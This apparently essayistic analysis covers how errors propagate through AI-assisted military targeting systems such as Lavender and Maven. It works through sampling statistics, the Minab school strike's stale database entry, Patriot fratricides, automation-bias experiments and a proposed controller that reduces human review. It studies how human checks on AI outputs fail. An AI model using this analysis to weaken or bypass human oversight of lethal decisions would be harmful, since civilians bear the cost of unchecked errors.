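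Two critics of the film question how much its witnesses could see. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, argues that intelligence and estimates of civilian harm were inputs to strike decisions, and that the film wrongly presents this part of the process as the whole. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. This objection has some force against claims about why commanders approved a strike, but less against an officer's account of how long he himself spent on each name.

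### What a 90 percent sample could establish

According to Abraham's sources, the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found it 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas.

If the account is right, the staff measured the list's precision, which is a relevant quantity, because they sampled people the system had marked. The figure therefore already reflects the base rate in the population. The sample was also large enough. If 360 of 400 people were correctly marked, the true figure would be between about 87 and 93 percent, allowing only for sampling error.

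The check therefore gave a fair estimate of how often the checkers agreed with the system on the list as it stood that day. The error rate among people actually struck could be much higher for several reasons.

The cut-off is one factor in how many people are wrongly marked. If the 90 percent accuracy figure applied to the longest list, of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked, or 0.16 percent of the roughly 2.3 million people in Gaza who were not militants. Because that population is so large, even a small increase in the share wrongly marked adds many people to the list. If a lower cut-off raised the share to 0.5 percent, the list would include more than 11,000 wrongly marked people. A sample taken at one cut-off doesn't measure the error rate at another, and Abraham's report doesn't give the cut-off used during the check.

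The 10 percent error figure also depends on what counted as a correct answer. Abraham describes the sample as testing affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere takes the 10 percent to be people outside its military wing. These are different standards, since Hamas also ran a government with police and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included some civil defence workers as operatives. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct result.

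The checkers may also have relied on the same evidence as the model. If both used phone records, and a militant had given his phone to his brother, both would have wrongly attributed the militant's calls to the brother, and they would have agreed because they used the same records. A check against independent evidence, such as captured membership lists, would be much stronger. The account doesn't say which evidence the checkers used.

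An average also doesn't show which groups of people the errors affect. The sources said that Lavender sometimes marked militants' relatives and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant. A list could be 90 percent right overall and still be mostly wrong about these groups. A sample of several hundred might include too few of these people to measure their error rate.

Finally, the sample covered only one stage. It did not measure whether the tracking software linked the person to the right house or whether he was inside. If 90 percent of marked people were militants and 80 percent of strikes found the intended person at home, both would be true in 72 percent of cases if the errors were independent, and in at least 70 percent even if they were not. The 80 percent is invented because no public figure exists. The sample also included only people Lavender marked, so it could not show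 how many militants the system missed.

### How strikes can become data

A completed strike creates a record that can influence later decisions. This is a danger for any system that learns from the results of strikes, though public accounts don't establish that Lavender or Maven does.

If score is unrelated to whether a target is really a launcher, about 31 of the 40 strikes in the vehicle search hit launchers and 9 hit something else. If the unit records every completed strike as a destroyed launcher, and developers add the 40 images to the training set as confirmed launchers, nearly a quarter of the new labels are wrong. The mislabeled images show the kind of vehicle that the models already misclassify as a launcher, so retraining increases the models' confidence in the same error. With the worst ranking, 25 of the 40 labels would be wrong.

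Good damage assessment can reverse this effect. If analysts recognize 6 of the 9 false targets from the wreckage, only 3 of the remaining 34 launcher labels are wrong. The 6 corrected cases become some of the most useful training examples because they are convincing false targets. Developers still learn only about the vehicles that the force struck, so they don't find out whether any of the 66 lower-ranked candidates were real launchers that should have ranked higher.

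In a system that rates people partly by their contacts, one wrong label can raise other people's ratings. A book on building such a "target machine", which Abraham attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, suggests raising a person's rating if they share a WhatsApp group with a known militant. If the military kills a civilian and records him as a militant, everyone in his groups gains a link to a "known militant", and some of them may cross the cut-off. If a later sample check relies on the same database, their labels will look well supported, and the measured precision may rise while the true precision falls.

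Officers may also check a system less after it has performed well. B. said that officers at first checked Lavender's output for mistakes, but checked only the target's sex after finding that the system was right most of the time. With less checking, officers find fewer errors, so the system seems to need even less checking.

To break such loops, a military must be able to trace a bad outcome to the model output that led to it. Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, reports that the US military says it cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. The question arose over a February 2024 airstrike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Without a record of the model's role, developers cannot count his case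 as a model error or use it to correct a model.

In July 2026, The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon had scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and cut staff at its main centre for preventing civilian casualties. The department was also developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. If that assistant draws on the same target files that planners used for the strike, it could confirm the original mistake.

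## What does the record of fielded targeting systems show?

Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published an end-to-end reliability figure for Maven, and none is public for any other fielded targeting pipeline. The record consists of a few old accuracy scores for single stages, counts of strikes, and accounts of particular failures. Journalists pieced together most of those accounts from anonymous officials and satellite images. The accounts show how an error passed from one stage to the next and why the checks in between didn't stop it, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

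### Old accuracy scores and new strike counts

The best-known figures are still those Bloomberg reported in 2024 from Pentagon data, which put Maven's models at about 60 percent correct and human analysts at 84 percent. In bad conditions, the models' score fell below 30 percent. Developers have since had more than two years to retrain the models, so these figures are out of date, but no newer ones have replaced them.

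The drop in accuracy in bad conditions is probably the most lasting finding in the data. If 3 in 10 images came from bad conditions and the models got 30 percent of those right, an average of 60 percent would mean about 73 percent accuracy in good conditions. A unit fighting in clear weather would then get much better accuracy than one fighting in snow, even though both had been given the same average. Weather is also a shared cause of error, so several stages get worse on the same day.

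Bloomberg's figures also compare Maven with the analysts, but in practice analysts accept or reject what the models detect. The errors hardest to catch are those that both would make. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 6 percent of cases (the models' 40 percent error rate multiplied by the analysts' 16 percent). If the analysts failed only on objects that the models also got wrong, both would be wrong in 16 percent. We cannot tell from the two separate scores which figure is closer to the true rate.

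The numbers officials have given since then describe speed and volume. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. A count of targets struck, like the 13,000 reported for the first 38 days, doesn't show how many were correct. An accuracy of 99.5 percent would mean 65 wrong targets among the 13,000, and 95 percent would mean 650.

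ProPublica cites a US-based monitoring group's early count of more than 1,200 civilians killed in Iran, including nearly 200 children. A death toll can't be converted into a precision figure, because civilians can die in a strike on a genuine target, and a strike on a wrongly listed empty building may kill nobody.

### A mature technology with a mixed record

Some specialists think the technology has improved since its earlier scores. Shelby Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which provides and examines satellite imagery for the US military. In *Sensing the Threat*, a personal paper hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, she argues that computer vision is mature and that slow adoption is now the problem. She names two functions as proven: change detection, in which software compares new images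 of an area with a baseline, and persistent monitoring, in which it follows objects such as vehicles and launchers over time.

Her evidence includes Maven's years of use; the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, where automated detection let fewer staff do targeting in less time; and the war in Ukraine, where commercial imagery let the public follow Russian troop movements. She adds that agencies treat model output as advisory even when models do better than people working alone.

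Given Pierson's own caveats, the claim of maturity is strongest for detection and weakest for the fine classification on which a strike depends. She notes that most analysis only requires knowing that an object is a tank, but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. That takes finely labelled images, which go out of date as an enemy modifies or disguises its equipment. Secrecy rules often keep developers away from the images they need for retraining, and approval procedures prevent necessary model updates. She also finds little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores or on how error propagates through analysts' products.

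An attack in Syria in October 2019 shows that the outcome can be bad even when the detector works. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, describes the attack, drawing in part on Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha, and most of their surveillance was pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, known as Barakat.

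Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results, so the status of the men remains disputed.

If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly found a vehicle, and the first error was one of classification, when a passing car was treated as a threat. The error arose at the point where the software alerted a commander in the middle of a raid, and the commander's judgment was the check that failed. In a test of the detector alone, the episode would count as a success and an improvement on human observers. Similarly, in Pham Cong and Luong's driving experiments, a better detector found a bus, but the next step put it in the wrong place.

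Maven's software also arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase where US special forces were stationed. Shabibi reports that civilian harm rose after its introduction and finds no evidence that it made targeting more accurate. The finding about accuracy is much safer than any claim that Maven caused the increase in harm. The first Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, so strikes would probably have become more frequent and less restricted without any new software. The Pentagon still classifies which strikes Maven's algorithms assisted. In Manson's book, Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, calls US operations there "more of a free-for-all" than those in better-known wars.

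Recent figures from Somalia show how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. ProPublica reports that monitors recorded 21 US strikes and 189 deaths there in 2024. In the first year of Trump's second term, they recorded at least 125 strikes and up to 359 deaths, a count that includes fighters. Total deaths nearly doubled, while deaths per strike fell from 9 to about 3. An analyst who attributed these changes to software could blame it for the higher total or credit it for the lower rate. A fair test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same period, but only the military has the records needed to do this.

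### Minab: how a school stayed on the target list

The best-documented failure, which began in a database, was the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least two missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had made a preliminary finding of US responsibility. US forces were attacking an adjacent Revolutionary Guards navy base, which had once included the school building.

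Counts of the dead have converged but still differ. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In April, the prosecutor for Minab county announced 156 deaths, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Iranian officials had reported at least 175 in March. Many reports still attribute to Iranian state media a count of 168 children and 14 adults, but the prosecutor described 168 as the earlier total for everyone killed. Outlets seem to have turned that total into a count of children as they repeated one another.

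The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, had labelled the building as military. The label was presumably correct when it was first entered. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base. Later images show that watchtowers were gone, three public entrances had opened, and there were play areas, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The entry became wrong without anyone changing it, and a test on the day it was entered would have found no error. A database therefore needs repeated testing, unlike a fixed set of images.

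In 2019, nearly seven years before the strike, an intelligence analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The correction therefore never reached the commanders. In Le and Huynh's terms this was a transfer failure, because the analyst's check worked but the interface did not pass on the result.

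The Decoder describes the database, known as MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office criticized long-standing defects in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

Reviewers looked at the Minab building several times afterwards, and none of them updated the database. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target (Kaine, 2026). Repeated approval adds little evidence if each reviewer starts from the same record. If one reviewer has an 80 percent chance of catching a stale entry, four equally reliable reviewers working independently would miss one in 625, but four who all repeat the first one's reasoning would miss one in five.

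Old images alone may not explain the mistake. The imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder, which would date it to about 2019. The fence had stood for roughly three years by then, and an image from 2018 showed the painted walls and a football pitch. If these dates are right, the school was visible even in the outdated imagery, and the mistake was partly that people misread it or did not look at it. CNN's sources said the written record was even older, at more than ten years.

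### The last checks before the strike

CNN reported in July that analysts had been under heavy pressure to update thousands of records in the weeks before the war. According to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a detailed account of that report, they began with moving targets likely to be struck early and sites that directly threatened US forces. Fixed facilities were a lower priority, so nobody updated the file on the base beside the school.

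This was itself a ranking problem. The order made sense for missile launchers, whose positions go out of date in hours. But the analysts were apparently ranking records by military urgency rather than by the chance that an old record had become wrong. The record for a building that no one has examined in ten years may have a high risk of error even if the building is the least urgent target on the list.

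According to CNN's three sources, alerts in the database warned users that the intelligence on certain targets was years out of date and had to be verified again. A target needed a senior officer's approval to join the strike list, and senior commanders gave it despite the alerts. Two sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said the commanders did so for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

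Here an automated check worked but people overrode it, perhaps with some reason. If most of the old fixed sites triggered the same alert, officers could not have used it to identify which sites had become schools. An alert based on age has high recall for stale entries but low precision for wrong ones, since most old entries on military bases are probably still right. The officers could have acted on the alert only by delaying a large part of the list or finding more people to check the entries.

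Officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, then created the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's data. Reuters (2026) also reported that the officials who built the target packages appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. This step turned a description of known age into a precise position, and nothing in the coordinates showed that the label behind them was ten years old.

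According to the New York Times, Central Command's officers are responsible for checking what they receive and should verify old DIA data with fresh imagery or data from the NGA. A former senior defense official cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that a site in the database may not be reviewed again until planners consider a strike, so catching outdated data can depend on Central Command's check.

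It isn't clear how much review took place before the Minab strike. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is not known whether it began vetting, an optional process that tests the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a human review should also have taken place 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but military experts could not say whether anyone did. Pierson calls this kind of comparison, known as change detection, mature. It may have failed to help at Minab because it depended on a reviewer first noticing something odd.

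The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose job includes looking for schools, had lost most of their staff. These teams map where civilians live and work, and they check and update the no-strike list. The program once had about 200 staff, and former members told ProPublica that around 90 percent of it no longer exists. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Nobody has established publicly whether the school was on the no-strike list. In September, a Bloomberg investigation reported that no civilian-harm official had reviewed the site.

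The loss of the civilian-harm team matters more than the team's size suggests, because it used different evidence from other reviewers. It started by examining the civilian surroundings, while they started with a military target and checked whether it was still valid. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so a search that started from public sources would have had a good chance of catching the error even if the target file was unchanged.

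After the coordinates were set, the remaining stages appear to have performed well. A precision weapon severely damaged the building listed in the file as a target, so engineers who measured only guidance accuracy would have recorded a hit.

### Human error or over-reliance on Maven?

Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, which they thought reflected a common human error in wartime. Investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. The newspaper added that Claude, the language model then connected to Maven, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

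Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, went further and blamed the people who compile target lists. The base was a fixed site, and planners choose such sites far in advance, probably from a list the US has built over decades. The military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that software would have been less likely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

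Nearly the same failure occurred long before Maven, which gives this reading some support. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA had relied on outdated maps, and military planners assumed that it had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were "spread thin".

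Bloomberg's September investigation attributed a larger role to Maven. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the investigation in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, and its headline overstates the findings. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review listed over-reliance on AI as a contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. With Maven, staff built and vetted proposed target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

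Palantir told Bloomberg that neither the data in the system nor the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Its statement about the data is consistent with everything else reported about who maintains the database. But the staff's expectation had some basis, because Palantir's 2023 brochure advertised warnings about ageing intelligence and nearby protected sites. The brochure doesn't show that Central Command had those warnings turned on, or that they covered entries from a database built in the 1980s.

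The reports from CNN and Bloomberg seem to conflict, since one describes alerts that commanders ignored and the other describes an alert that never came. They could both be true if the warnings appeared in the target-development database but were not passed on to Maven. Staff working in Maven would then have received an approved target without the alert that somebody had already dismissed, and would have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that the data was sound. No public document confirms this explanation.

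Sources also disagree about whether Maven chose the site. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended it as a target, while Albergotti's sources say people had picked it years earlier. Both accounts could be true, because Maven can suggest and rank targets from a database, and if an entry is false, the recommendation inherits the error. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. That wouldn't settle the dispute, since a person who approves a record in a hurry may contribute very little to the decision.

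Most of the disagreement disappears when the first error is considered separately from the failure to catch it. The first was a human error in the database. Military experts told Albergotti that if the entry had identified the building as a school, it would have come off the list, however fast Maven worked. The evidence that the strike also required Maven is weaker, because reviewers working much more slowly had passed the site for years. Over-reliance on the software better explains why nobody caught the error in the final days. Because 1,000 targets had to be ready for the first day, people had less time for each one and more reason to assume that the software had already checked it.

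Former officials similarly told O'Connor that AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed while people struggled to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said that forces deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A platform can meet that goal and still make the whole process less reliable if the number of records grows faster than the capacity to verify them.

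At Minab, each party also relied on another. Central Command's officers used the DIA's label, some staff trusted Maven to detect problems, and Palantir regarded data quality as its customer's responsibility. Each position was reasonable on its own, but together they left nobody clearly responsible for checking the age of one database entry.

### What remains unreleased

Nearly all of this comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has confirmed little of it. An investigator from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, and the command kept them. A US official told Cohen that the case needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers. EconoTimes reported that, as of 23 October, the inquiry was still unpublished and the role of AI unresolved. The New York Times reported officials' views in the second week of the war, so Bloomberg's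 sources could draw on a much fuller inquiry, though neither set of officials has had to defend its account in public.

The military also left out the third phase of its normal three-phase damage assessment, which might have produced better evidence. The first two phases, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its intended target, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts from the DIA usually go through all the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this phase by early July, and they called the omission unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

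The delay matters because, if other entries in the database had the same fault, the people using them had no detailed account of what to look for. The sources said Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has nevertheless tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

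### A near-boarding and the Patriot losses

An error in a language model's answer can enter an operation much as a false database entry does. In 2026 a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, and the mistake reportedly came close to causing a boarding. The chatbot's classification error passed into operational planning, where people can easily mistake a fluent sentence for a verified finding. The boarding did not go ahead, so the error stopped somewhere before the last step. There are more chances to catch an error about cargo than one about a distant vehicle, because shipping documents and port records can provide evidence independent of the model.

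The Patriot air-defence system left far less time to correct mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. In a third case, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. Patriot software then used fixed rules instead of machine learning, but the system was the same kind of pipeline, in which radar detected an object, software classified it from its movement, and a crew decided whether to fire.

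The first error with the Tornado was in classification. A British inquiry found that the software had misclassified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew received that label and had about a minute to act. An electronic identification system should have caught the mistake by exchanging coded signals with the aircraft, but it didn't work on that flight. The battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited the crew's access to the wider air picture.

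The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the losses in a 2005 report on Patriot's performance. It found that the identification system had performed poorly in the war, a problem that training exercises had already revealed. Air-defence sensors also shared too little of what they detected. Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. Identification signals, the shared air picture and the crew were meant to be three separate checks, but the first two were largely missing and the crew relied on the classification it was supposed to check.

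The report also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot defended. With some 60 batteries operating, there were millions of occasions on which one of them could misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to occur. Patriot avoided shooting down friendly aircraft on 99.995 percent of sorties. However, it engaged only eleven targets, the nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so its precision was about 82 percent.

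## Can a human reviewer or a second model catch the errors?

How many errors a human reviewer or a second model catches before they do harm depends on its catch rate, the share of the errors reaching it that it stops. A reviewer at the end of a pipeline sees only the false targets that every earlier stage accepted, and these are probably harder to recognize than the average false target.

A check's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor measure of how many errors it catches. If 99.5 percent of the records on a list are right, an officer who approves all of them without looking is 99.5 percent accurate but catches none of the errors.

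In the search among 10,000 vehicles, 81 launchers and about 25 false targets reached the final list. As an illustration, suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of the false targets when judging each image before seeing the model's label, but only 40 percent after seeing it. That leaves 5 false targets in the first case and 15 in the second. The table adds the case in which correlated errors let 248 false targets through, and assumes that the reviewer approves every real launcher.

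| False targets reaching the reviewer | Catch rate | False targets left | Precision of the approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 5 | 94% |
| 25 | 40% | 15 | 84% |
| 248 | 80% | 50 | 62% |
| 248 | 40% | 149 | 35% |

The reviewer in the last row stops 99 false targets and the one in the first row stops only 20, yet the last row's approved list is much worse. The number of mistakes a reviewer finds is therefore a poor measure of how safe the approved list is. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5 percent of launchers also removes 4 of the 81 real ones from the list.

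### Experiments on people who check software

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Romeo and Conti (2025) note in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that earlier reviews covered traditional decision software and that research on modern AI-driven work is still limited. No published experiment reports what share of errors trained analysts catch when using Maven.

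In the closest large experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten test rounds. In each round, they gave an answer, usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

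People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. That understates the advice's influence, because random advice on a two-way choice agrees with the first answer about half the time. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in about 46 percent of the rounds where it disagreed with their first answer.

Knowing a little about AI seems to have made people more willing to follow it. After AI advice, the estimated chance of people switching their answer was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. People who had got every practice aircraft right switched 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got none right.

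Switching was sometimes right, since half of the advice was correct. The respondents also had good reason to doubt themselves, because on average they identified 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft, barely better than guessing. A trained analyst would do much better and might switch less often. But everyone in the experiment committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow detection box from the start and has no earlier judgment to defend.

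The experiment also provides some evidence that people can use advice well. Among respondents who had done poorly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn counted the switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse. About half of these switches were improvements among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

If 70 percent of the changes a person makes after seeing advice are improvements, the person and the adviser could do better together than either does alone. Suppose the person's first answers and the advice are each right half the time, and the person changes one answer in five. The final answers would be right 58 percent of the time, because the person mostly follows the advice when it is right.

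The potential gain for targeting is larger. Bloomberg's old scores were 60 percent for Maven's models and 84 percent for analysts. If the models and analysts erred independently, a person who always knew which of the two to believe would be right 94 percent of the time. An analyst who always followed the model would be right 60 percent of the time.

People and software can also divide the work. In the satellite service that looks for ocean waves, only about one radar image in 20 shows a wave, so experts working alone would examine about 80 images to find four, compared with about five after the improved model has filtered them. The experts can then remove the remaining false alarm, which makes the result more precise than the model's list. The model misses a third of the waves, however, and experts can recover those only by also searching the images it discarded.

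### Less time and fewer errors to find

In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, respondents had 7 seconds instead of 10, and the pictures hid more of the aircraft. Respondents were 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in these rounds. The harder rounds always came last and changed both the time and the picture, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

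The pace of the Iran war tested human review more severely. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites a statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, that AI had helped cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. Brennan argues that analysts must still know when to question the machine. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

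Software does not shorten every part of a check. If independently checking one target takes 30 minutes, checking the 1,000 targets of the war's first day would take 500 hours, or about 42 people each working a 12-hour shift. In one such shift, a team of ten would have about 7 minutes per target. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which had been reduced to one person, would have 43 seconds. This time pressure results partly from staffing decisions, especially for fixed sites that planners can examine months before a war.

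Rare errors are also harder to catch. Psychologists studying visual search, including baggage screening, have found that people miss a larger share of the items they are looking for when those items are rare. Horowitz and Kahn's results can't be used to estimate the size of this effect in targeting, because the advice in their study was wrong half the time.

Suppose a list is 99.5 percent correct and an officer reviews 40 records a day. Over a 38-day campaign, the officer reviews 1,520 records, of which about 8 are false. If the officer catches 40 percent of the false records, they notice about 3 and may conclude that the system errs once in 500 records, when the real rate is once in 200.

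One remedy is to put known false targets into the queue without telling reviewers which they are. Reviewers then see errors more often, and the unit learns what share of them they catch. The test items have to resemble the mistakes the models make, because obvious fakes are easy to reject.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

An automated check can withhold a classification when an image looks unlike anything in the training data. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a classifier trained on summer images of exposed targets, which is likely to make mistakes on winter images of partly hidden ones.

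The classifier's confidence score may not reveal the problem. Most classifiers give each type a raw score z and convert these scores to numbers that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

confidence in type i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all types j)

If the raw scores are 4 for launcher, 1 for truck and 0 for bus, the confidence in "launcher" is 94 percent. If they are −6, −9 and −10, it is still 94 percent, because only the differences between the scores matter. A shed that resembles none of the three types can therefore receive the same confidence as a clear picture of a launcher. Lowrance and colleagues interpret these outputs as the probability that a target is present, but that interpretation is correct only if the model is calibrated and the object is one of its types.

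A rejection rule can be based on the size of the raw scores, or on the image's distance from the training images in the network's internal features. The rule uses the same image as the classifier, but it also compares that image with the training data, which the confidence score does not do.

Suppose 10 of the 25 false targets in the vehicle search are unfamiliar objects such as sheds, and the other 15 are trucks that closely resemble launchers. A rule that rejects 90 percent of unfamiliar objects and 5 percent of everything else would stop 9 of the unfamiliar objects and about 1 truck, or 40 percent of the false targets. It would also reject about 4 real launchers, and probably more if some were under nets. Most of the lookalike trucks would pass, as would most decoys built to look typical.

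### A second model or a second sensor

Asking the same model again is a weak check. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, a second call repeated most of the first call's errors, and comparing the two answers would not reveal those.

A different kind of sensor adds new information about the object, but it can still detect a much smaller share of the first sensor's misses than of all objects. In the driving data of Cao and colleagues, the lidar detector found 60 percent of all objects but only 42 percent of those the camera detector had missed. Using the 60 percent figure to predict how many of the camera's misses lidar would catch would therefore give too high an estimate, though 42 percent is still a considerable gain.

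The right second source depends on the kind of error. Radar can help show that a "launcher" is a plywood decoy. It would have been little use at Minab, where every sensor would have shown a building and the question was what people used it for.

Many apparent second sources also just repeat the first. Klare reports that Maven merges its data feeds into what Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called a "common operating picture", so two officers looking at it may be relying on the same original report. According to Albergotti, military lawyers scrutinize Central Command's long-standing target list. A lawyer who receives a file describing a naval building can judge whether a naval building is a lawful target, but can't tell from the file that children study there.

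Checks after a strike have the same weakness if they draw on the original target file. Defense One (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that AI tools helped both pick targets and assess battle damage in the Iran war.

### The West Point proposal

Lowrance and colleagues at the US Army War College propose sending uncertain cases to people and letting software pass high-confidence ones to the next stage. A satellite search could produce thousands of detections within seconds, and if analysts had to inspect every one, targets would wait in a queue while the enemy moved or fired.

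The proposed controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories. Its inputs are the model's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". Four of the controller's nine rules then apply with equal weight. Each rule specifies a level of human involvement between 0 and 1, and the controller averages the four levels.

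If the average is above 0.75, people must verify the output of every stage. Below 0.25, software runs every stage up to the final validation. Between those values, a person steps in if the classifier's confidence or the assessment of risk to civilians and friendly forces fails a strict threshold. A human always makes the final decision to fire.

Having a reviewer check only the targets with low confidence scores saves time, and it could work well if the model's errors have low scores. Suppose 20 of the 25 false targets do. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the false targets they check would stop 16, leaving 9 to go forward. But all 25 have already passed two models, so many may have high scores. If only 5 have low scores, the reviewer stops 4 and 21 go forward.

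The paper treats the officer at the end of the chain as a failsafe that makes it safer to skip earlier inspections. But that officer may assume somebody has already looked closely at the record. If the officer caught 40 percent of those 21 false targets, about 13 would remain.

The dial adds no evidence about the target. It lets a commander accept more errors to act faster, which may be sensible when troops are about to be overrun in open country. The controller would also have had little input at Minab, because a database label an analyst entered years earlier normally has no model confidence attached.

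Lowrance and colleagues recommend that analysts look for missed targets by spot-checking raw images without any cue from the software. This adds new information because the analyst examines places that the detector ignored, but it takes a lot of work when targets are rare.

Nobody has yet tested the controller, and the paper lists experiments as future work. It also suggests that a later version could learn when to involve people using a penalty each time a human corrects one of its decisions. Automation bias could undermine that plan. If reviewers catch 40 percent of errors, the other 60 percent would count as successes in training, and the controller would learn to involve people less often.

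### Finding a problem without fixing it

An automated audit can examine the evidence passed between stages. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested one in a civilian pipeline that used the language model GLM-5.2 to handle 60 cases based on consumer complaints. One stage made a decision, the next audited the evidence, and a third tried to recover from any problem. Rahman ran each case with clean evidence and with three damaged versions, in which details were lost in a summary, missing, or contradictory.

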